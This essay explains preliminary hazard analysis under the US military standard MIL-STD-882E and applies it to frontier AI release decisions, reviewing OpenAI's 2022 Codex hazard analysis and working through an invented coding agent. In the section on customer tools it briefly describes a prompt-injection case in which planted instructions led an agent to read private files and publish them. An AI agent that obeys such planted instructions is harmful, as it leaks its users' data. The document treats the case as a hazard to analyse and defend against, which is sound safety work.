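# Preliminary hazard analysis for frontier AI release decisions

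## What preliminary hazard analysis is and what it gives a decision-maker

Preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) is an early step in system safety engineering, in which engineers look for ways a system could hurt people, property or the environment while they can still change the design. Analysts list the system's hazards, give each a first rating for severity and likelihood, and propose ways to remove or reduce each one. The result is usually a table with one row per hazard. The best-known version is in the US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E.

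Chemical engineers also use the initials PHA for process hazard analysis, a detailed study of one chemical process. US workplace safety rules require plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals to do this study and repeat it every few years. A preliminary hazard analysis can cover any kind of system and is done at the start.

### The terms

The terms have narrower meanings here than in everyday speech. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that causes death, injury, illness, property loss or environmental damage. The event itself is called a mishap. The department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) distinguishes the condition from the substance with the example of fuel, which is a hazard only when it is somewhere nobody wants it. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard, such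 as a corroded pipe or a mistaken command.

The term "mishap" covers only unintentional harm, except that environmental damage counts even when it results from a planned event. It therefore excludes harm from someone who deliberately uses a system to injure others. This is tolerable for a missile programme, because other parts of the military deal with enemies and saboteurs, but for an AI model that strangers will use, it leaves out much of what people worry about.

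Risk combines severity, which is how much harm a mishap could do, and probability, which is how likely it is. The 2012 standard has four severity categories, numbered 1 to 4, and six probability levels, lettered A to F, so an engineer can write a risk as a short code such as 2D. A table called the risk matrix converts the code to a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low.

Initial risk is the first assessment of a hazard, and it stays on file as a fixed baseline. Residual risk is what remains after mitigation. The 2012 edition of the standard does not define residual risk, but the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), defined it as what remained once "all mitigation techniques have been implemented or exhausted". The 2012 edition does define target risk, the level that the program manager plans to reach, and event risk, the risk of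 a particular configuration during a particular event, such as a test or a first deployment. Engineers still use the older term. For example, the Department of the Air Force's (2026) safety rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, define initial risk as the level before mitigation and residual risk as the level after it.

A residual rating describes the risk that remains with existing safeguards in place. If a table labels planned target ratings as "residual", anyone who signs it off is accepting a level of risk that nobody has yet achieved.

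### The eight elements

The Department of Defense divides system safety work into eight elements. They normally run in the order below, though a programme may have to repeat some of them. The government's program manager and the contractor who builds the system share the work.

1. **Document the system safety approach.** They record how risk management fits into the engineering, which requirements apply and who may accept risk. They also set up the hazard tracking system, or hazard log, which holds every hazard with its ratings, mitigations, checks and acceptances.
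2. **Identify and document hazards.** Analysts go systematically through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment. They draw on records of past mishaps and on experience with similar systems.
3. **Assess and document risk.** Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level, and from these a risk code.
4. **Identify and document risk mitigation measures.** Analysts propose measures and estimate how far each would lower the risk. Removing the hazard altogether has first claim; signs, training and procedures come last.
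5. **Reduce risk.** The programme weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, then selects measures and puts them in place.
6. **Verify, validate and document risk reduction.** Engineers check by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the measures are there and that they work.
7. **Accept risk and document.** An official with the right authority accepts the risk before the programme exposes any people, equipment or surroundings to it. For Serious and High risks a representative of the users must formally agree beforehand.
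8. **Manage life-cycle risk.** After the system enters service, the program office watches for new hazards and for changes in the system, its users and its missions. A new hazard, or a known one that turns out worse than its rating, needs a fresh acceptance.

A PHA is a first pass through elements 2, 3 and 4. Completing it doesn't reduce any risk or mean that anyone has accepted the risks.

### What Tasks 201 and 202 must deliver

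Besides these general requirements, the standard contains optional numbered tasks that the government can write into a contract. If a contract cites the standard without naming a task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, so a programme can comply fully with MIL-STD-882E without producing a document called a PHA.

Task 201 is the preliminary hazard list. The contractor draws it up shortly after the government begins to compare possible solutions to a military need, when there may be little more than a concept to examine. The contractor reads mishap reports, hazard logs, test documents and lessons learned from similar and older systems. At minimum, the contractor must enter a brief description of each hazard and its causal factors in the hazard log.

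Task 202 is the PHA itself. The contractor now has to rate the severity and probability of every hazard using "the best available data" and name possible mitigations for each. The task description lists twenty places to look for hazards. Some, such as ordnance, energy sources and crash safety, concern weapons and vehicles. Others would apply to almost any system: software (including software from other suppliers), connections to other systems, human error, operating modes and malfunctions. The results go into the same hazard log, where later work can amend them.

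The PHA is "preliminary" to that later work. Eight more analysis tasks follow in the standard, including analyses of the system's requirements, of each subsystem, of the whole system and of its operation and support. One stated purpose of the subsystem analysis is to find hazards that earlier work missed, so the Department of Defense plans for an incomplete PHA. In 1977 it had already described the PHA as an "initial safety assessment" and as the framework for the analyses after it. It also acknowledged that engineers can seldom put a number on probability so early, and that severity alone would generally be enough to set priorities in the first phase of design.

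When PHA is used elsewhere, its rough first ratings therefore do little harm as long as someone refines them before the system reaches its users. If the PHA is the last analysis before the decision, the decision will be based on those rough ratings.

### One row, from hazard to re-rating

The row below shows how the analysis works in a conventional case, using an invented example of a compressed-air tank in a workshop. The row's layout roughly follows the one the Department of the Air Force prescribes for its test centre.

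| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Air stored at high pressure beside a workbench |
| Causal factor | The compressor fails to switch off and the tank's only relief valve sticks shut |
| Mishap | The tank bursts and kills a worker |
| Exposure period | The service life of the tank |
| Initial risk | 1C, High |
| Proposed mitigation | A second relief valve of a different type |
| Re-rating | 1D, Serious |

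The mishap is in severity category 1 because it could kill someone. The engineer judges that, with a single valve, a burst is likely at some time in the tank's life, which is probability level C. The row must include the exposure period because, as the Air Force rules state, a probability has no meaning without one. A burst that is unlikely this week may be quite likely over thirty years.

The engineer then goes through the possible mitigations in order of preference. Doing without stored pressure would remove the hazard, but the workshop's tools need it. A second valve interrupts the sequence that leads to a burst, so it lowers the probability from C to D. The severity stays at 1 because a tank that does burst will still kill.

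It would have been easier to tell someone to watch the gauge, but the Air Force rules put the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between one in a thousand and one in ten. They therefore set a minimum probability rating, on the test centre's own scale, for any major mitigation that relies on a person.

1D is a target until someone has fitted and tested the valve, and then it becomes a residual rating. The risk level is still Serious, and the users' representative has to agree before an official can accept the risk.

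A decision-maker can learn from such a row what the harm is, how bad and how likely the engineers think it is, and which one component the improvement depends on. The codes across the whole table show which hazards should get money and testing first, and whose signature each one needs. The rows do not settle whether to go ahead. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so whether a risk is acceptable depends on someone's recorded decision. The PHA is meant to inform that decision early, and in 1977 the Department already wanted a summary report of the safety work at the end of each development phase for this purpose.

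### The standard's history and its present state

The first edition of MIL-STD-882 dates from July 1969. The 1977 edition, 882A, already contained the PHA in recognisable form, with a separate analysis for each design concept under consideration. The 2000 edition, 882D, moved the task descriptions from the standard to a separate reference collection. Government and industry asked for them back, and 882E restored them, including the PHA, in May 2012. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, compared the eight elements of 882D and 882E and found the fundamentals unchanged, with more detail in 882E.

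The Department issued Change 1 to the 2012 edition on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change was meant to cover civilian harm, meaning deaths and injuries among civilians, and damage to civilian objects, that result from military operations. The Department wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. Change 1 added a definition and a type of requirement to consider. None of the changes Hales lists alters Tasks 201 or 202.

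A larger revision has been slow. The Department decided in February 2021 to set up a joint working group, which first looked for an outside standard that could replace its own. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, an industry standard from SAE International. The group rejected that standard too, partly because it did not require a risk matrix or approval before exposing people to a known hazard.

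The group then turned to the faults of 882E. DeLuca and Vega (*MIL-STD-882E*, October 2024) reported 62 gaps in the standard. At that point it could still be revised, replaced or cancelled, and the Air Force would write an edition F, in increments, only if the Department's standardization council approved. The Department of the Air Force still cited 882E with Change 1 in its rules of 1 May 2026, so a successor had evidently not replaced it by then.

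The standard in force has no guidance on AI, as Green (2023) notes in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. Green also describes a January 2021 draft of edition F that tried to supply some. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" and noted that software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which machine learning is not. The draft brought AI into the software safety process, but its tables for grading the criticality of AI functions were unfinished. The only change Green lists for the PHA is early work with the data set. That is sensible advice for a system that picks out vehicles in a video feed, but it is much less helpful for a general-purpose model, whose training data include a large part of the public internet.

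AI developers who want to use the procedure must therefore adapt it themselves. The standard does include a rule for software in general, which rates how much control the software has instead of how often it fails.

### The decision to release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Its developer can choose among several kinds of release. In internal use, the company's own staff run the model, perhaps as an agent that writes and executes code on company machines. Limited access extends it to outside testers or selected customers on agreed terms. Public access opens it to anyone through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, tighten safeguards or switch the model off. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make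 up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

One model may pass through several of these, with different safeguards each time. In the Department's terms, each is a separate event that exposes different people to a different configuration and needs its own rating and acceptance. The procedure fits fairly well up to this point. But the workshop tank had a drawing, a known pressure and one use, whereas no analyst can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and the developer will keep changing the model, its tools and its safeguards after release. We therefore need to check which steps of a PHA still give the person making the release decision information they can rely on, and which would only produce an entry in a table.

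## A published trial: OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex in 2022

OpenAI tried such an adaptation on its own model Codex and published the hazard analysis in July 2022. Codex was a language model further trained on public code from GitHub so that people could describe a program in English and get the code. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) based *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* on MIL-STD-882E. They assumed that customers would reach the model through a programming interface (an API) or GitHub's Copilot assistant, so they rated the hazards of releasing it.

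Codex was a weak code model by today's standards. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and found that its success rate fell by a factor of two or three with each step they added to a request. In one test they gave it four numbers and asked it to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four. Its code left out one of the subtractions and didn't return the product.

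The 2021 paper contained a prose summary of the hazard analysis, which its authors hoped would "encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in machine learning. The 2022 paper added the scales, the decision rules and three sample rows, so readers can check how the ratings work.

### Why they tested ability first

Khlaaf and colleagues ran a capability evaluation before they listed any hazards, and they admit that this order "may seem counter-intuitive". They explain that a conventional analyst already knows a good deal about what the system can do and how it fails, as the engineer with the compressed-air tank knows what pressure does to steel. Nobody had comparable knowledge of a language model that wrote software, so the team had to evaluate what the model could do before it could say which harms were plausible.

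The team listed things that make a programming task hard, drawing on formal specification, the field that states in precise logical terms what a program must do. They then tested Codex on problems of each kind. It could handle two or three interdependent variables but had difficulty with four or more. In a short program, it could meet a simple safety condition, such as never dividing by zero. It failed every time at programs whose parts run simultaneously and must be synchronized. It could not design a system of several modules from a general description, such as the requirements for an aircraft. A human expert had to read and classify the outputs, and the team reported the results in words, without scores.

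This order of work makes sense for any model whose abilities are unknown, and developers still begin by testing ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the policies that AI companies, including OpenAI, began to publish in September 2023, which explain how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and then mitigate them. But a capability test helps to estimate likelihood mainly when the model lacks the ability, because harm that depends on that ability is then unlikely. If the model has the ability, the analyst still has to find out how many people will ask it for help, how often, and what they will do with the answer. Codex's test problems gave no information about this.

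### Six sources of hazard and four kinds of loss

The team looked for hazards under six headings:

- applications, such as health, government and safety-critical systems
- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its user intends
- system design and implementation, including the user interface and the documentation
- regulatory and legal oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental impacts

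Khlaaf and colleagues compare their method to a preliminary system hazard analysis. The military standard schedules that task after the PHA, but the method they describe is close to a PHA. They found several kinds of hazards. Programmers might trust the tool so much that they stop checking its output, which the team calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Customers might use licensed code without knowing it, or run into export controls. Some programming jobs might disappear.

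They then defined four losses, the harms that a hazard could lead to. Direct harm covers injury to body or mind, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, violations of human rights and the erosion of democratic structures. Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation covers cases where the model's output is a significant cause of someone hurting others or themselves. Discriminatory harm means contributing to systemic harm against a group. Consequential error covers bad judgements by people or institutions that affect someone's quality of life, which excludes trivial mistakes such as a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

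Khlaaf and colleagues include malicious users in these definitions, whereas the standard covers only unintentional mishaps. All four losses, however, concern information that the API creates or provides, which suits a model that suggests code to a programmer. The definitions would need rewording for an agent that runs its own code, because it can do damage without providing information to anyone.

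### The rewritten severity scale

The team judged the usual severity definitions insufficient for language models and wrote new ones. The table compares the new definitions with those of the Department of Defense.

| Category | MIL-STD-882E | Codex analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more | Death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, or irreversible significant environmental damage |
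| 2 | Permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Permanent partial disability; injury, incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; consequential error for many people; or reversible significant environmental damage |
| 3 | Injury or illness that costs working days, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Injury or consequential error for a few people, or reversible moderate environmental damage |
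| 4 | Injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a loss under $100,000 | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

The team dropped monetary loss from every severity category. This is an odd omission for a coding tool, since bad code often costs money without injuring anyone. It also leaves no economic criterion for grading job losses and widening inequality, which the team lists under economic impacts, one of the six sources of hazard.

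"Direct harm" in category 1 is a worse problem. The team's examples of it include abusive output that causes someone to suffer. Read literally, the scale puts an insulting code comment in the same category as a death. A minor injury belongs in category 1 as direct harm and in category 3 or 4 as an injury. Two careful analysts could therefore follow the definitions and still rate the same event two or three categories apart.

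### The decision bands

The team kept the standard's likelihood levels from A (frequent) to E (improbable) and left out F (eliminated). Each code falls into one of four bands, and each band has an instruction. The last column of the table below gives each code's risk level in the 2012 matrix.

| Decision in the Codex analysis | Codes | Level in MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and put it right at once | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | High, except 3A, which is Serious |
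| Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Serious, except 2D and 3C, which are Medium |
| Acceptable with management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Medium |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E | Low |

If "unacceptable" corresponds to High, "undesirable" to Serious and so on, 17 of the 20 cells match. The other three, 2D, 3A and 3C, are one step stricter in the Codex analysis. The Codex rule for the top band is also worded more strictly, since it requires operations to stop, while the standard lets an official accept a High risk.

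These differences probably come from an older edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882C, published in 1993. It contains a matrix whose four bands match those for Codex in every cell, and it uses the term "hazard risk index", which Khlaaf and colleagues use for the risk code. They cite only the 2012 edition. The Department of Defense offered the 1993 matrix as an example and warned that it would not fit all programmes.

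The Codex version also changes who decides on an undesirable risk, and this matters more than the three cells. In 1993 the decision belonged to the "managing activity", usually the government body buying the system. In the Codex version it belongs to upper management, which for an OpenAI release presumably means OpenAI's own. This moves the authority from the customer to the developer, and the Codex version has no counterpart to the users' representative in the 2012 standard.

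### The three sample rows

The published table has three simplified rows, paraphrased here.

| Hazard | How harm could follow | Before controls | Proposed controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex gives people the means to build safety-critical systems that otherwise take a state's resources | A malicious group describes an aerospace or weapons system, Codex writes working parts of it, and people die | 1E | Limit the number of requests; limit the generation of helper functions | 3E |
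| Codex writes code with built-in bias | A programmer asks for code that sorts people by gender or race, and the resulting application misgenders or stereotypes them | 2B | Rules on use and access; blocked outputs; documentation; better choice of training data | 2C |
| Codex answers buggy code with more bugs | A programmer using Copilot extends a faulty program, and the new flaws expose its users' data | 2B | Code analysis and security tools; further training; documentation | 2C |

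In the weapons row, the controls change the risk code but not the decision, because 1E and 3E both fall in the band that management may accept after a review. The 2012 matrix also rates both as Medium.

The row also puts the improvement in the wrong half of the hazard's rating, lowering severity instead of likelihood. A rate limit caps how many requests a customer can make in a given time. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend it as a general way to slow risky applications, and suggest that developers record normal usage so that they can spot suspicious volumes. Both measures would make a mishap less likely but no less deadly, because a working weapon built with Codex's help would kill just as many people however slowly Codex supplied the code. The limit on helper functions might lower severity by confining users to simpler software, but the row gives no argument for a drop from death to a few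 injuries. Perhaps the team changed the severity because the hazard already had the lowest likelihood on their scale.

This would matter once the model improved. If the likelihood rose from E to D and severity stayed at 1, the code would be 1D and upper management would have to decide. An analyst who still credited the controls would get 3D, which needs only a management review. At likelihood level C, a code of 1C would stop operations, but 3C would not.

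The E rating rests on Codex's inability to write anything beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks, and later models do not have that limit. The team wrote that the risk might increase as the model advanced, and they named continuous evaluation of its abilities as the check on this row. Even for Codex, E is a strong claim. The Department of Defense generally takes it to mean a probability below one in a million, and a set of test problems graded by hand can't establish a rate that low. The tests show only that Codex failed at much easier tasks than this one.

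The other two rows matter more for the release. Both are rated 2B before controls, where the rule is to stop operations, and 2C after them, where upper management may accept the risk. So OpenAI could offer the model under its own rule only if the controls lowered the likelihood by one letter. The team concedes that how far each control lowers the index is "still an open question", so the 2C ratings are only targets. The rows also give no exposure period or number of users, so it is hard to say what observation would have separated a B from a C.

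Of the three rows, the bug row has the best evidence for its initial likelihood. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues gave Codex prompts that contained subtle bugs and found that it wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model. They still expected this behaviour to be "unlikely to cause significant harm in current models". A year later, the hazard analysis gave it a rating that calls for stopping operations, although all five people who wrote it had also worked on the 2021 paper. The first assessment may have been about a single model's behaviour and the second about its effect across everyone who used Copilot. The experiment shows only that the bugs occur. The severity of 2 is a matter of judgement, because it depends on where programmers put the code and who relies on it.

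For the bias row, the team adds a third consideration, the distribution of harm, because the damage may fall mainly on one group. A two-character code cannot record this, so the team notes it beside the 2B, and it does not affect the band. A looser rule in the 1993 standard might have worked here, since it let programmes use social, economic and political implications to set priorities among hazards with the same index.

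The table also has columns for verification, where the team lists checks such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and human evaluation. It has no column for risk acceptance, so a reader can see that a 2C rating required a decision by upper management, but not whether anyone made that decision or why.

### Khlaaf's later position

Khlaaf (2023) returned to the method in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf still recommended MIL-STD-882E as a foundation, rather than hardware engineering techniques that count random part failures. But Khlaaf now found it unclear how anyone would apply the Codex method across many applications, and called its six sources of hazard "too general" to yield a systematic search.

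The proposed remedy, an operational design domain, comes from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as a motorway in clear weather. For AI, Khlaaf divides it into the application, the people involved, the component or interface through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The analyst works through combinations of these and does a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

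This would make the search for hazards more orderly, but it would take much more work. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, each with many uses, and a developer that opens a model to the public can't choose among them. The 2023 version also does little to improve the ratings. It restores asset loss to the severity scale, without dollar amounts, but keeps "direct harm" in category 1. It drops the decision bands. It treats estimating likelihood as out of scope, on the ground that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. The sample row in its template, about a skin-cancer classifier that fails on darker skin, gives an initial rating of 2B and leaves the mitigations and new rating blank.

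Khlaaf has been more influential, or at least more insistent, as a critic of how AI laboratories talk about safety. In system safety engineering, a system that does exactly what its makers intended can still be dangerous. Khlaaf objects when developers treat alignment with human values as safety, because alignment is a requirement about what the system should do, and the analyst still has to ask what harm follows when the system meets it. Khlaaf also objects to how they use "red teaming", which in computer security means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. By the computer security definition, the Codex table misuses the term in two of its three rows.

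Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use the term "safety revisionism" for the general pattern, in which AI companies and AI safety organisations borrow safety engineering terms and give them weaker meanings. The paper is a polemic about military AI, and it suggests that this practice serves to speed up adoption, which is harder to establish than the change in meaning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) supports a milder version of the complaint, finding that new safety practices for frontier models often diverge from established risk management. Khlaaf has kept to the position. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, contrasted existing risk assessment methods with what the institute calls unsubstantiated claims about extinction in a November 2026 WIRED article.

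In the 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that earlier attempts to bring safety practices to AI never established how much risk society is willing to tolerate, an objection that applies directly to the Codex bands. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. The Codex analysis fails Starr's test on both counts, because it left the decision on undesirable risks to upper management and took its cut-offs from an old military example. A public threshold would have settled who decides how much risk is too much, but OpenAI still could not have determined which side of it Codex was on. That requires an estimate of deaths per person per year, and the team had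 only letter ratings.

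## Setting the boundary and listing the hazards

An analyst has to define the system before listing its hazards. The Department of Defense defines a system as the combination of equipment, software, people and information that performs a set function in known surroundings with specified results. The compressed-air tank fits this definition, but a general-purpose model has no set function or fixed surroundings.

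### The example release

In this invented example, a developer wants to open a coding agent to the public. The model stays on the developer's servers. A customer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands, looks things up on the internet and installs software until the task is done. It doesn't ask for approval at every step. Customers can connect their own tools, such as a database or an email account. The developer expects one million sessions a day, each running from a customer's request to the end of the task.

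Three of its hazards will go through every later step of the analysis:

- **Hazard A:** the agent damages a customer's data.
- **Hazard B:** the agent enters an outside system without permission.
- **Hazard C:** a malicious user gets substantial help with a serious attack.

These are short names. Strictly speaking they describe mishaps, and the hazard in each case is the condition that makes the mishap possible.

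### The twenty headings of Task 202

An analyst carrying out Task 202 must consider how each of twenty items might contribute to a mishap. The table groups these items and gives a counterpart for the coding agent where there is one.

| Headings in Task 202 | Counterpart in the example release |
|---|---|
| Components; software; off-the-shelf items | The model, the program that passes its commands to a computer, the safety filters, open-source packages |
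| Interfaces and controls; interfaces to other systems | Customers' tools, websites, other agents, the means of stopping a session |
| Operating environment and constraints | The customer's computer, its network and the permissions on it |
| Procedures for operation, testing, maintenance and emergencies | How staff test the model, update it and shut it down |
| Modes | Public use, internal use, testing with safeguards off |
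| Event-unique hazards | The launch, or a switch to a new version |
| Human factors and human error | A user who approves commands without reading them |
| Malfunctions | A filter that stops working, a tool that returns a wrong result |
| Inadvertent activation | An action that nobody requested |
| Health hazards | Effects on users' mental health |
| Environmental impacts | Electricity and water for data centres |
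| Built infrastructure and support equipment | Data centres, logging and monitoring systems |
| Energy sources; ordnance; hazardous materials; material compatibilities; life support and crash safety | None in the model itself |

By this count, eleven headings carry over almost unchanged, four (inadvertent activation, health, environment and infrastructure) need a looser reading, and five have no counterpart. The loss of "energy sources" matters most, because mishaps often begin when stored energy escapes, so engineers look for it. Permissions play a similar role in a coding agent. An agent with the password to a company's live database can do far more damage than the same agent without it, so an analyst could reasonably replace "energy sources" with "permissions and passwords".

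Under the software heading, the analyst must consider commands that the software gives inadvertently, fails to give, gives at the wrong time or gives in the wrong magnitude. For example, an agent makes an error of magnitude if it deletes a whole folder when the customer wanted one file removed.

None of the twenty headings covers what a system can do for a stranger, or what it tends to do when a task goes badly. AI companies have nearly the opposite gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many of their safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and on tendencies, such as undermining safeguards, but pay less systematic attention to how customers connect a model and who can reach it. A developer needs both lists, because the military headings would lead an analyst to hazards A and B but probably not to C, which a typical company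 framework would put near the top.

### A system without a fixed use

A military contract for Task 202 can include a concept of operations, which describes how the users plan to use the system, so the contractor doesn't have to guess what it is for. The contract can also name hazards for the contractor to examine or leave out. Nobody can write a concept of operations for a public coding agent. The developer can state some intended uses, but a safety analysis also has to cover foreseeable misuse, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

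Some people deal with this by narrowing the product. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) confines its method to agents built for one task, on the grounds that precise safety requirements are hard to write for anything broader. NVIDIA has a detailed repository of hazards drawn from incident reports, market data and consultation. Its safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes this approach as suitable for a model with "a known use case". For frontier models the company gives a much shorter list: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. These are subjects to investigate, and each would have to be broken down into many rows of the hazard list before anyone could rate it.

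*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, says it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. That is a fair description of the field, but a developer can make the problem smaller by drawing the boundary around what the agent can access instead of how customers use it. The analyst of the coding agent can't list the purposes of a million sessions, but can list what the agent can read, change, send and run in any of them. Whatever the customer's purpose, the agent can destroy a database only if it can write to it. This approach works well for hazards A and B but less well for C, because an attacker can take the agent's advice and use it on another computer.

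### Tools the developer never sees

The developer of the coding agent has no technical data on the tools its customers will connect, whereas in a defence programme the government can supply such data on off-the-shelf products for the contractor to analyse. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Doshi and colleagues say that the protocol provides only minimal and optional descriptions of what a tool does, and that its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted.

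The danger often comes from a combination of tools. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which someone planted instructions that led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading and publishing were both ordinary functions, so an analyst who examined each tool separately might have passed them both.

Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Software outside the agent would check these labels and block forbidden combinations. They tested the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description of the tools and messages, and the rules eliminated the leaks within that model. The result depends on the labels being honest, and they accept that an open market in tools would need some further means of establishing trust.

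Until such labels exist, the developer can write its assumptions into the hazard log. For hazard A, it might assume that the agent can't reach the customer's backups. The rating then holds only for customers who keep their backups out of the agent's reach, and the developer has to tell them so. The customer therefore has to do an analysis too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no standard way to list the dependencies in such a chain or to divide responsibility for the points where products meet, so probably nobody will be responsible for some hazards.

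### Deliberate harm

Hazard C falls outside the standard because the Department of Defense limits "mishap" to unintentional harm. One solution is to widen the definition, as the Codex team did when it included losses involving malicious users. This has precedent in systems engineering, where slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) define safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones.

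The alternative is a separate threat analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) distinguishes misuse, where people intend harm, from accidents, where they do not. The distinction matters because attackers look for ways round obstacles, unlike physical faults such as a corroding valve. Analysing an attacker means asking who would want to use the agent, what else they could use and how they would respond to a safeguard. Safety engineers do not usually have the expertise to answer these questions.

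The example release uses both solutions. The hazard log includes deliberate harm, so hazard C has a row and someone has to accept its risk, but the evidence for that row comes from a threat analysis by people who study attackers. If C stayed in a separate security document, the person deciding on release might never weigh it against the other two hazards.

Koessler and Schuett also describe structural risks, such as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. These risks may be serious, but they do not fit the log well under either definition, because they have no single harmful event to rate and no change to one product would remove them.

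### Lists, workshops, tests and records

Developers can fill the hazard log from several sources, including risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended taxonomies after reviewing ten risk assessment techniques from other industries. A taxonomy helps developers avoid overlooking a whole category of risk, but it takes a long time to build and may look more complete than it is if no data supports it. An entry such as "cyber offence" is also too general for a hazard log, so the analyst still has to work out which condition in this product could lead to which event.

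Expert workshops produce more specific entries. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group combines features of a process with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the coding agent, combining "more" with "files changed" produces a version of hazard A. However, engineers developed these methods for bounded and predictable systems, and they are harder to apply to a frontier model because it can do so many things. The list of hazards also depends on who takes part. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) studied text-to-image models in art through three workshops with 15 professional artists and interviews with eight people who built, evaluated or managed such models. The artists knew how people used these models in creative work, which the developers could not have learned from the model alone.

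Unlike a workshop, red-teaming records what the model did, and it can reveal behaviour nobody predicted. But it covers only the situations the testers think to create.

Incident records show what has happened elsewhere. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they include events that attracted attention more often than the most likely or most severe ones. Incident records also can't include kinds of event that haven't happened yet.

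### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards in a system whose parts all work as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that normally meant touchdown. It shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface, according to the INCOSE slides, and the lander crashed. Checking each component for faults could have missed this, because the accident came from how the legs, signal and software interacted.

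Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps. Here they are for hazard A.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** The analyst names the losses to prevent and sets the boundary. The loss is a customer's data, and the boundary takes in the agent, the customer, the customer's computer and the developer's filters.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The customer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the computer, and the computer returns results. The filters can block a command.
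3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be dangerous.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step does most to make the search systematic. Suppose that a customer asks the agent to move records to a new database. The command to delete could be unsafe in these ways:

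- The agent gives it when it shouldn't, and deletes records that the customer still needs.
- The agent doesn't give it when it should, and leaves private records on a shared computer.
- The agent gives it too early, before the copy is complete.
- The deletion stops too soon or goes on too long, so that some old records survive or some new ones disappear.

The early deletion leads to a loss scenario much like the lander's. The copying tool reports success when it has only accepted the job, and the agent then deletes the original. The tool's report is correct by its own definition, and the agent's command would be correct if the copy existed. The analyst can derive a safety constraint that the agent must not delete the original until a separate check has counted the records in the copy. In the PHA row for this hazard, the early success report is a causal factor and the separate check is a possible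 mitigation.

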